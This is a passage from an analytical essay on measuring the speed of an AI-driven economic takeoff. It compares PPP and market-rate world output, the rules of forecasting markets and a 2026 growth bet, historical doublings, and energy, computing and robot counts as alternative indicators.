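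PPP can also give the higher figure for world growth. China has about 17% of world output at market rates and nearly 20% at PPP, so if China alone grew 30%, world growth would be 7.6% at market rates and 8.3% at PPP. If the United States and China both grew 30%, it would be 14.6% at market rates and 12.2% at PPP. Growth is already becoming more concentrated. According to The Korea Times, the IMF now finds that 32 countries account for 95% of global growth, down from 54 in April.

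Market rates also move for reasons that have nothing to do with production. If world output is 100 and the dollar rises 20% against every other currency, the dollar value of non-American output falls from 74 to 62, so world output in dollars falls 12%. The American share rises to 30%, which raises world growth in the example from 10.0% to 11.0%. Careful statisticians hold exchange rates fixed when they calculate real growth, so a swing changes only the weights, but a simple comparison of dollar totals includes the whole swing. In 2022, the dollar value of world output rose 4.3% while real output at market rates rose 3.4%. Those figures imply that prices rose less than 1% in a year of very high inflation, because the stronger dollar reduced the dollar value of other countries' output.

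### Cheap services and what automation does to them

Poor countries look larger at PPP mainly because their services are cheap. The standard explanation for these low prices is the Balassa–Samuelson effect, which Béla Balassa and Paul Samuelson described in 1964.

Suppose a rich country and a poor one each have one shirtmaker and one barber. Shirts trade internationally at $10. The rich country's shirtmaker produces ten a day and earns $100, while the poor country's produces one and earns $10. Both barbers give ten haircuts a day. Barbers have to earn about as much as shirtmakers, or they would make shirts instead, so a haircut costs $10 in the rich country and $1 in the poor one. At market exchange rates, the rich country's output is $200 a day and the poor country's is $20, a ratio of 10.

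The gap in physical output is smaller, because both countries get ten haircuts. The rich country's output is 1.8 times the poor country's at the rich country's prices ($200 to $110) and 5.5 times at the poor country's prices ($110 to $20). PPP comparisons average such ratios, much as a Fisher index averages growth measured at each of two years' prices. The geometric average here is 3.2.

Suppose a machine can cut hair for $1. The rich country buys it, and its barber starts making shirts. The poor country has no reason to buy one, because its barber is just as cheap. If we ignore the cost of the machine, the rich country produces 20 shirts and ten haircuts, worth $210. Prices are now the same in both countries, so the rich country's output is 10.5 times the poor country's by either method. The poor country's share of the combined output at PPP has fallen from 24% to 9%, although its people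 have the same goods and services as before.

Extrapolating between surveys would miss much of this. A Fisher index puts the rich country's growth at 69%, and applying that growth to the old PPP ratio gives a ratio of 5.4, while a new survey would give 10.5. So during a takeoff, PPP figures could be badly out of date and later revisions could be very large, in this case by a factor of about two.

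If AI does most services at a similar cost everywhere, PPP weights should therefore move toward market weights. But they could move further apart if AI multiplies the output of factories and offices but not of barbers and nannies, because wages in rich countries would rise and make a haircut there even more expensive relative to one in a poor country. Current AI systems are much better at advice and programming than at cutting hair, which suggests that the price gap between rich and poor countries will widen for personal services and narrow for office work. I don't know which effect would dominate.

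### Forecasts and the rules that settle them

Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts from its users, posted a question on Christiano's test a month after his essay. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) repeats his wording, and in April 2025 its 221 forecasters gave it a 57% chance, with the middle half ranging from 40% to 65%. WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020) asks whether there will be a four-year doubling before 2050, and stood at 43% in October 2025, with 92 forecasters. Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) asks whether an eight-year doubling will finish before a two-year one, and stood at 61% with 45 forecasters.

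The 57% and the 43% look inconsistent. The question about the order of the doublings is due to resolve at the start of 2050, and a slow takeoff before then requires a four-year doubling before then, so its chance can't exceed 43%. Many forecasters probably answer on the assumption that output will double within four years at some point. Almost any one-year doubling lies inside a four-year doubling, so on that reading the figures imply roughly a 25% chance of a slow takeoff before 2050, an 18% chance of a fast one and a 57% chance of neither. The 57% forecast on the order of the doublings therefore probably doesn't mean that a slow takeoff is likely.

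The phrase "world output" in these titles leaves the conversion open, as Christiano's essay does. Forecasters seem to use market rates when they have to name a number. A Metaculus question listed beside one by RyanBeck (2022) asks for GWP in 2020 dollars. Its 13 forecasters expected $101 trillion for 2025, $129 trillion for 2030 and $175 trillion for 2035. Applying the IMF's growth rates to its 2020 totals gives about $103 trillion for 2025 at market rates and $172 trillion at PPP, so the forecasters must have been using market rates. Their forecasts imply growth of about 5% a year to 2030 and 6% a year from then to 2035.

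Other questions use a threshold of 30% growth in a year. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, used the same threshold to define "explosive growth" in a report on whether it will happen by 2100. In Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), 174 forecasters gave a 58% chance that growth reaches 30% in some year within 15 years of human-level AI. Forecasters on another question expected real world GDP to exceed its previous peak by 30% for the first time in 2055, with a 25% chance that this happens before the end of 2035.

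Matthew Barnett's market on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, has the most detailed rules of the questions about world output. *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* resolves to yes if GWP in any year before 2035 exceeds 130% of its highest previous level. The market's probability was 25% in May 2025. The GWP figures must be adjusted for inflation and come from the World Bank, the IMF, the United Nations or another highly credible institution. The rules don't mention exchange rates or PPP. Their worked example uses a GWP of $100 trillion in 2025, which weakly suggests market rates because it is closer to the market-rate total than to the PPP one.

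The omission could determine how the market resolves. If the American economy grew 120% in a year while others grew 3%, world growth would be 33% at market rates and 21% at PPP. Barnett's rules require only that one of the named institutions report enough growth, so the market should resolve to yes, though someone could reasonably object by citing the IMF's headline figure, which uses PPP. A total in current dollars adjusted only for American inflation would be worse. Even with ordinary 3% growth, the market would resolve to yes if the dollar lost about a quarter of its value against other currencies in a year. Barnett reserves the right to exclude unreliable figures, and he would presumably exclude this one.

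Measuring from the previous peak is useful because it avoids counting recovery from a slump as new growth. According to the IMF, world output at PPP grew 6.7% in 2021, but it had fallen 2.7% the year before, so it ended up only 3.8% above its earlier peak. At market rates it ended up 3.3% above. Christiano's test doesn't measure from the previous peak, so if a war halved world output and output recovered within four years, the recovery would count as a four-year doubling and so, strictly, as a slow takeoff.

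Prices in small markets like these deserve little weight. Barnett's related market for 30% growth before 2027 was at 3% in July 2025. That is too high, because growth would have had to reach about ten times its usual rate by the end of 2026. Another market, *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years*, was at 10%. Its rules don't specify a GDP series, a deflator or a method of currency conversion, though they list the record for annual world growth as 6.58% in 1964. Whether 2021 beat that record depends on how countries are weighted, since the IMF's figure for that year is 6.7% at PPP and 6.5% at market rates.

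### The August 2026 bet

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet that avoids the conversion problem by covering only one country. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill bet $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll bet $40,000 against them and Andrew Ho bet $200,000, at odds of 4 to 1.

The fast-growth side wins if real GDP per person in the United States, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above its previous peak. The peak is the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, whose chained index already adjusts for price changes. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate. Revisions after settlement don't change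 the result. If the bureau abandons the series, an arbiter decides the outcome.

Only humans count in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. Otherwise, if statisticians counted as many AI systems as people, GDP per person would halve, and the fast-growth side could lose during an enormous boom. The clause applies only to the population figure, however. If the bureau began to count computing that AI systems use for their own purposes as consumption, GDP would rise and the fast-growth side would benefit.

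These terms are much more precise than those of any question about world output, but the bet doesn't settle Christiano's question. If American output grew 15% while other countries grew 3%, world output would grow 6.1% at market rates or 4.8% at PPP, less than in 2021 on either measure, so the fast-growth side could win in a year when world growth looked unremarkable. Even if AI had transformed daily life, that side could lose if people spent most of their money on new goods whose supply grew slowly.

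Quality adjustment might affect the settlement date more than the result. If AI spending and quantities keep growing at their 2025 rates, as in the earlier path, American growth first passes 15% in 2028 with quality adjustment and barely passes it in 2029 without. The fast-growth side would win either way, though without adjustment the result could be close enough to need the third estimate.

The odds imply a 20% chance of fast growth. Both sides were willing to bet at those odds, but neither forecast 20%. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* calls the disagreement genuine and important, and sides with Moll. The odds are also hard to reconcile with Barnett's market, which gave a 25% chance to 30% world growth, a much more demanding outcome, with only one more year for it to happen. If the United States were the only country growing fast, its economy would have to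 more than double in a year to raise world output by 30%. I would trust the bet more than the market, since its stakes are large and its terms clear. Even so, the fast-growth side may stake less than its forecast would justify, because an extra $100,000 is worth less in a world where everyone is becoming rich.

### How often has output doubled this abruptly before?

If fast takeoff by Christiano's definition had happened several times before, people should be less surprised by another. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled in four times as many. It found two apparent cases:

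- Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years.
- Output doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, with no earlier doubling on record within 24,000 years. This seems to coincide with the start of farming.

The Industrial Revolution isn't on the list because output had been speeding up for long enough beforehand. A third case nearly qualifies, since output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but hadn't doubled in the 1,200 years before. AI Impacts excludes it because an earlier 1,200-year period, ending in 1200, did contain a doubling. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so much of the later growth was recovery, which a previous-peak rule would discount.

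The data are poor. AI Impacts took them from Wikipedia, which relied mostly on DeLong's estimates. For ancient times, these derive from population figures, so the check there really measures population growth. DeLong used 1990 international dollars, a PPP unit, so the check doesn't test growth at market rates, which couldn't exist for most of the period. Both exceptions fall where the estimates are furthest apart. For the older one, AI Impacts had to extrapolate from output growth of $0.6 billion in the last 15,000 years before farming. At that pace, output would have taken 45,000 years to grow by the $1.8 billion needed to double. A note from May 2020 also describes the spreadsheet behind the check as "temporarily wrong", and the note was still there when AI Impacts last updated the page that September.

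The check is therefore weak evidence that fast takeoff is rare, and weaker evidence about how rare it is. It seems fairly safe to say that no fast takeoff happened in the last two thousand years, because the data for that period are denser and growth sped up over centuries.

### Watching the leading country

Kokotajlo, who objects to using output for this purpose at all, accepted in a discussion of his essay that it is better to watch the GDP of the most advanced countries than GWP, since growth will presumably speed up in a few countries first. In the example above, American output doubles every 2.6 years, while the world takes 8.6 years to complete its first four-year doubling at market rates and 11.5 years at PPP. Someone watching only the world figure would therefore see the speed-up at least six years later than someone watching American output.

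The Industrial Revolution offers some evidence that one country's growth can speed up well before world growth does. A critic of Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that Britain's population, a rough proxy for output when most people lived near subsistence, grew 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, while the world's grew only 0.18%. Britain's rate had been 0.14% over the previous five centuries. An observer watching Britain would have had reason to suspect a new era by 1700, about 150 years before growth in world output really picked up. Kokotajlo conceded that this weakened his historical argument, though he still thought that people could lose control of the outcome before growth accelerated anywhere.

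But an observer in 1500 would have had to choose Britain. Spain, which was about to build the larger empire, grew only 0.13% a year over the same two centuries. The choice may be easier now, since most of the leading AI companies are American, but output may not grow fastest where the models are made. The IMF puts 2025 growth at 2.1% in the United States and 8.7% in Taiwan, which makes many of the chips.

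National figures also show events that a world total would dilute. Guyana's economy grew 63% in 2022 and 34% in 2023, more than doubling in two years, because of offshore oil. Ireland grew 16% in 2021 and 12% in 2025, and its figures depend heavily on where multinational companies book their profits. An AI company could move its income from one country to another in the same way, and American GDP would change while GWP stayed the same. American output also excludes the imported parts of a server, which world output includes, so American figures can leave out much of a boom in building AI hardware.

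A workable compromise is to apply the doubling test separately to each very large economy, say any with at least a tenth of world output at PPP, which currently means the United States, China and the euro area. Guyana and Ireland would not be tested individually, and nobody would have to guess in advance which economy will lead. Each series would already be in one currency, so neither exchange rates nor PPP surveys would affect the growth rates. The growth rates would still depend on each agency's index method, and China's fixed base-year prices could make an AI boom there look much larger than the same boom in the United States.

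## Energy use and other physical measures

Statisticians can add up energy use across countries without an exchange rate and compare it between years without a price index, which makes it the obvious alternative measure of the size of the physical economy. They still have to decide what counts as energy, and that decision matters most for solar and nuclear power, which might well supply an economy of machines.

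### Primary energy, final energy and electricity

Primary energy is energy as people first obtain it, such as the heat stored in coal, oil or uranium. Final energy is what reaches users, such as petrol in a tank, gas at a boiler or electricity at a socket. Most of the gap is heat that power stations waste. Electricity makes up about 22% of the world's final energy and 30% of China's, according to Evans and Nam (2026) at the climate news site Carbon Brief. Users waste a lot more after delivery. Of every 105 units of energy that go into transport, nearly all of it oil, only 20 move people or goods.

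Total energy supply, the usual measure of primary energy, counts the heat in coal, oil, gas and nuclear fuel as they enter the system, but for wind and solar it counts only the electricity they generate. Until 2024, the best-known annual survey instead used the "substitution method", which credited clean sources with the fossil fuel that power stations would have burned to generate the same electricity.

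The table applies both methods to 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, which equals 3.6 exajoules (EJ). It assumes that coal plants turn 40% of their heat into electricity and nuclear plants 33%.

| Source of 1,000 TWh | Total energy supply | Substitution method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coal | 9 EJ | 9 EJ |
| Nuclear | 10.9 EJ | 9 EJ |
| Solar | 3.6 EJ | 9 EJ |

Solar and nuclear power each supplied just under 9% of the world's electricity in 2025, but nuclear counts for about three times as much in total energy supply. If a country replaces its coal plants with solar farms that generate the same amount of electricity, the energy it records for that electricity falls by 60%.

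A boom that runs on solar power therefore looks smaller than one that runs on coal. The world's total energy supply was a little over 600 EJ in 2025, and solar farms generated nearly 2,700 TWh. To add another 600 EJ, they would have to generate about 62 times their 2025 output in extra electricity, or 25 times by the substitution method.

Electricity use avoids the problem because meters record it on delivery. But it also grows when people switch from fuels to electricity for the same activities. The presidency of the next UN climate summit has proposed a goal of raising electricity's share of final energy from 22% to 35% by 2035. That would raise electricity use 59% even if total final energy use stayed the same.

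Published totals also differ. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts world energy demand in 2025 at 655 EJ, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). The agency may include more firewood and waste than other sources do. This difference hardly affects a doubling test as long as it stays roughly the same from year to year.

### What energy measures well

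Trammell recommends energy consumption as an index of how quickly we "spend the cosmic endowment", meaning the matter and energy in the universe that humanity and its descendants could use. In the comments on Trammell's 2025 post, Riedel says he thinks GDP measures how fast the world is getting what it wants. He expects it to grow rapidly after full automation if enough people want things without a natural limit, such as the exploration of other galaxies. Even if GDP growth stayed slow, energy use might rise wildly, and he says anyone who cares about that sort of change should measure it directly, for instance by energy use or the number of planets colonised.

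Energy use also has no path dependence. If an economy gains string quartets and then loses them, its energy use returns to what it would have been without them, but its chained GDP does not. Measuring energy use doesn't require guessing a price for robots that trade only with one another. Astronomers could estimate from a distance the energy use of the AI that consumes the solar system in a few days, even though it has no sensible GDP. A useless data centre draws little power, though GDP counts it in full.

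Energy use measures "spending" less literally than Trammell's phrase suggests. Burning coal uses up something that people could have kept, but solar power captures energy that would otherwise have escaped into space. For a civilisation that runs on sunlight, energy use therefore measures how much of the available flow it has captured, which is a good guide to its scale but not to how much it has used up.

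### Why energy and output diverge

Over the past 75 years, world energy demand has grown sixfold and the world economy 14-fold, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). On average, energy use doubled every 29 years and output every 20. The gap was wider in 2025, when output grew 3.1% and energy demand 1.3%, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). At those rates, output would double in 23 years and energy demand in 54. The Energy Institute puts growth in energy supply at 1.7%, which would double it in 41 years.

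Much of the difference comes from doing the same things with less energy. An electric car uses less than a third as much energy as a petrol car, so if all drivers switched and drove as far as before, energy use would fall. Anyone who measured economic growth by energy use would record a contraction.

The relationship between energy and output can also shift abruptly when economies change what they produce. In China, output per unit of energy rose by nearly 4% a year from 2010 to 2019, by only 0.6% a year over the next five years, and by more than 3% in 2025. The IEA says the slowdown needs more analysis, but attributes it partly to bad weather and partly to a shift toward exports and heavy industry. In the United States, energy demand rose by more than 2% in 2025, one of its fastest increases since 2000, partly because the winter was cold and partly because power companies burned coal instead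 of gas, which takes more fuel to generate the same electricity.

The effects of weather and fuel switching are far too small to cause a false doubling or hide a real one. The long trend is a more serious problem, because a forecaster has to know whether it would continue through a takeoff, and that depends on what the AI systems do.

### A takeoff confined to software

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The think tank Ember puts the world's total electricity demand that year at 31,779 TWh, as Switchgear Magazine reports. If data centres' use grew 50% a year, it would match today's world total after about ten years, since

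485 × 1.5^10.3 ≈ 31,779.

But only data centres that specialise in AI grew that fast in 2025. Electricity use by all data centres grew 17%. The IEA expects it to reach 950 TWh in 2030, which works out at about 14% a year, and expects use by the AI-focused ones to triple, at about 25% a year. The Energy Institute's count for 2025 is also much higher than the IEA's, at 788 TWh. The starting point matters less than the growth rate:

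| Annual growth in data-centre electricity | Years to match today's world total, from 485 TWh | From 788 TWh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (AI-focused centres in 2025) | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| 25% (AI-focused centres, projected to 2030) | 19 | 17 |
| 17% (all centres in 2025) | 27 | 24 |
| 14% (all centres, projected to 2030) | 31 | 27 |

On the fastest of these paths, data centres start from 485 TWh and grow 50% a year while all other uses stay flat. World electricity use then completes its first four-year doubling after 11.5 years. It never doubles in a single year, because even data centre use grows by only 50% a year.

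The work that data centres do could grow much faster than their electricity use. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, 50% more electricity would have powered at least 15 times as many of them. But the mix has changed, and making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, so the number of tasks has presumably grown by less.

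If the same rates held for five years with a fixed mix, though, data centres would do about 760,000 times as much cognitive work as in 2025 and use about 3,700 TWh of electricity. The extra electricity would equal a tenth of today's world electricity use. It would add about 2% to total energy supply if the power is solar, or 5% if it comes from gas plants that are 40% efficient. Efficiency can't improve tenfold a year for ever, but a takeoff in software might need only a few such years, so someone tracking energy use could miss it.

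The IEA estimates that growth due to AI would raise world energy demand in 2035 by only 1% to 4%, because the extra output would come mostly from knowledge-intensive services in rich countries. This estimate is for a far milder future than a takeoff. The IEA also thinks that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 EJ a year by then. Since 1% to 4% of present demand is 7 to 26 EJ, the savings might offset much or all of the increase.

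Energy supply affects how fast a software boom can go, because data centres need power stations, and firms are already competing for them. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. The IEA thinks such bottlenecks make the more aggressive scenarios for the next few years less likely, though it sees a chance of faster growth after 2030. But if data centres do far more with each unit of electricity every year, limiting their number only weakly limits what they can do.

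### A takeoff built on robots

Factories, mines and construction sites can't cut their energy use tenfold a year, so a takeoff that relies on robots would be much more visible. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) estimates how fast such a takeoff could go, assuming that AI can do all the work people do and that technology otherwise stays as it is.

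Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one holds. He treats robots and chips as additional products that industry must make, and applies a method of John von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could expand if it reinvested everything. He finds that physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction takes time. If the owners reinvested only half of output, it would double every 20 months. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference, because they are a small part of the total.

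When an economy grows at von Neumann's maximum rate, every industry grows in the same proportion. Steel, electricity and robots all double together, so every index shows the same growth, whatever its weights. Energy use is as good a measure of output as any other only in that case.

Power supply can still limit how fast an automated economy grows. Suppose a machine takes six months to build either a copy of itself or a power plant big enough to run one machine. Every new machine needs a plant, so adding both takes a year of one machine's work, and the number of machines doubles every year. If a plant takes 18 months instead, adding both takes two years of work, so the number of machines grows by 50% a year and doubles in 1.7 years. Binder finds a similar effect when he supposes that the automated economy gives up fossil fuels. Building solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at present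 costs would lengthen its doubling time to nearly two years.

Today's economy is far from von Neumann's proportions because it makes a lot of consumer goods and hardly any robots. Binder therefore models the transition separately, with 71 industries, and finds that electricity generation would double in about four years and double again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

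These results rest on one researcher's model. Input-output tables have a good record over short periods. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, who invented the method, used them to forecast American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But the 1950 economy was much like the one he had measured, and an economy of robots would buy very different things. Binder considers his estimate conservative, because firms would redesign production around machines instead of keeping methods meant for human workers. He acknowledges that he leaves out the rising cost of extracting raw materials as the best deposits run out.

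If some tasks can't be automated, workers who lose other jobs can do them. Binder estimates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. This assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining tasks, and that those tasks need roughly their present share of labour.

Natural resources would limit growth later. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs would slow growth only a little. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, while coal and gas would last longer but damage the climate. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), consider much faster replication than Binder does. In Trammell's summary of their argument, superintelligent robots that tried to copy themselves ever faster would probably reach roughly the octopus rate, 250,000-fold a year,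 before natural resources ran short. Trammell adds that resources could run short while growth is still fairly slow if one generation of robots fills the world before anyone invents a faster-copying one.

The supply of sunlight gives a rough idea of how far energy use can grow on Earth. People now use an average of about 19 terawatts, and sunlight reaches the Earth at about 174,000 terawatts, some 9,000 times as much. An economy that runs on sunlight could therefore double its energy use at most 13 times from today's level before it had to leave the planet. That would take 13 years at one doubling a year. At the octopus rate, it would take about nine months from the time when robots used as much energy as the whole world does today. Growth at that rate could not last long on Earth, whatever the value of what the robots made.

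### Counting chips or robots instead

Installed computing capacity is the natural physical measure for the software case that energy misses. Like energy, it needs no exchange rate, and it is closer than electricity to measuring how much thinking machines can do. But it has been growing too fast for the doubling test to be useful. American computing capacity has roughly tripled every year since 2023. The IEA, which tracks the largest AI data centres by satellite, found that their worldwide capacity more than tripled in 18 months. It therefore doubled in less than a year, while world output grew about 3%.

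A unit of computing is also harder to define than the joule. Counting servers wouldn't work, because the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold increase by 2027. Counting arithmetic operations works better, but it misses improvements in algorithms. If better algorithms let a laboratory get ten times as much from the same chips, it would have ten times as much AI labour but no more computing capacity.

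Counting robots has the same problem when the starting number is small. Suppose the number of general-purpose robots grows from 100,000 to 25.6 million in five years. It has doubled eight times, or about every seven and a half months, yet the robots are still a tiny workforce compared with the billions of people who work. By this test, a very fast takeoff would be under way even though most people had never seen one of the robots.

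It is also unclear what to count. A child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree sells for about $13,500, while Binder expects the robot workforce to consist largely of factory arms, self-driving excavators and cranes. A simple count would treat an excavator and a small humanoid as equal. To add them sensibly, statisticians would have to weight them by what they cost or what they can do, which again means choosing prices or adjusting for quality. They could instead count the human jobs that robots do, but that number becomes meaningless once robots do things that people never did.

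Counting robots treats machines of unequal usefulness as equal. Energy totals have a milder version of this problem, since a joule of electricity is more useful than a joule of warm water. But a joule has a fixed definition, so nobody can change the total by reclassifying machines, as they could change a robot count by including cranes.

The number of robots could also grow for a long time without adding much to world energy use. If a robot draws 500 watts and works around the clock, 20 million of them use 88 TWh a year, about 0.3% of the world's electricity. It would take about seven billion such robots to use as much electricity as the world does now. The steel mills and mines that supply them would add a great deal to that. Even so, robots could be doing a large share of the world's physical work well before energy use doubled.

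### Energy equivalents of four years and one year

Christiano's thresholds apply to output, and converting them into energy requires an assumption about how the two move together. Over the past 75 years, energy use rose by about 0.68% for each 1% rise in output. In 2025, it rose by 0.42%. Alternatively, output per unit of energy might keep improving at its 2025 pace of about 1.8% a year however fast the economy grew, because engineers wouldn't work any faster. With steady growth, the doubling times are:

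| Relation between energy and output | If output doubles in 4 years, energy doubles in | If output doubles in 1 year, energy doubles in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot economy, everything grows in proportion | 4 years | 1 year |
| Efficiency keeps its 2025 pace | 4.5 years | just over 1 year |
| Average of the past 75 years | 5.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Same ratio as in 2025 | 9.5 years | 2.4 years |
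| Software only | no doubling | no doubling |

On the 75-year average, the equivalent of Christiano's test would be a six-year doubling of energy use before the first 18-month doubling. There is little reason to trust that average in a takeoff, because the two kinds of takeoff lie at opposite ends of the table and the historical record isn't a mixture of the two. AI that speeds up engineering might also make energy efficiency improve much faster than it ever has.

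It seems better to keep the four-year and one-year thresholds and treat the energy version as a separate question about physical scale. Those thresholds are very demanding for energy. To double total energy supply within four years, the world would have to add about 150 EJ a year on average, 15 times the 10 EJ it added in 2025. To double electricity use in a single year, it would have to add nearly 32,000 TWh. The largest one-year increase from any single source, excluding recoveries from a crisis, was solar's 600 TWh in 2025.

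On Binder's path, electricity generation first doubles in four years and then in two. By this measure, a robot takeoff that later doubled generation in one year would count as slow, because the four-year doubling came first. If the automated economy gave up fossil fuels and settled at a doubling time close to two years, generation would never double in one year, and the test would not classify the takeoff as either slow or fast.
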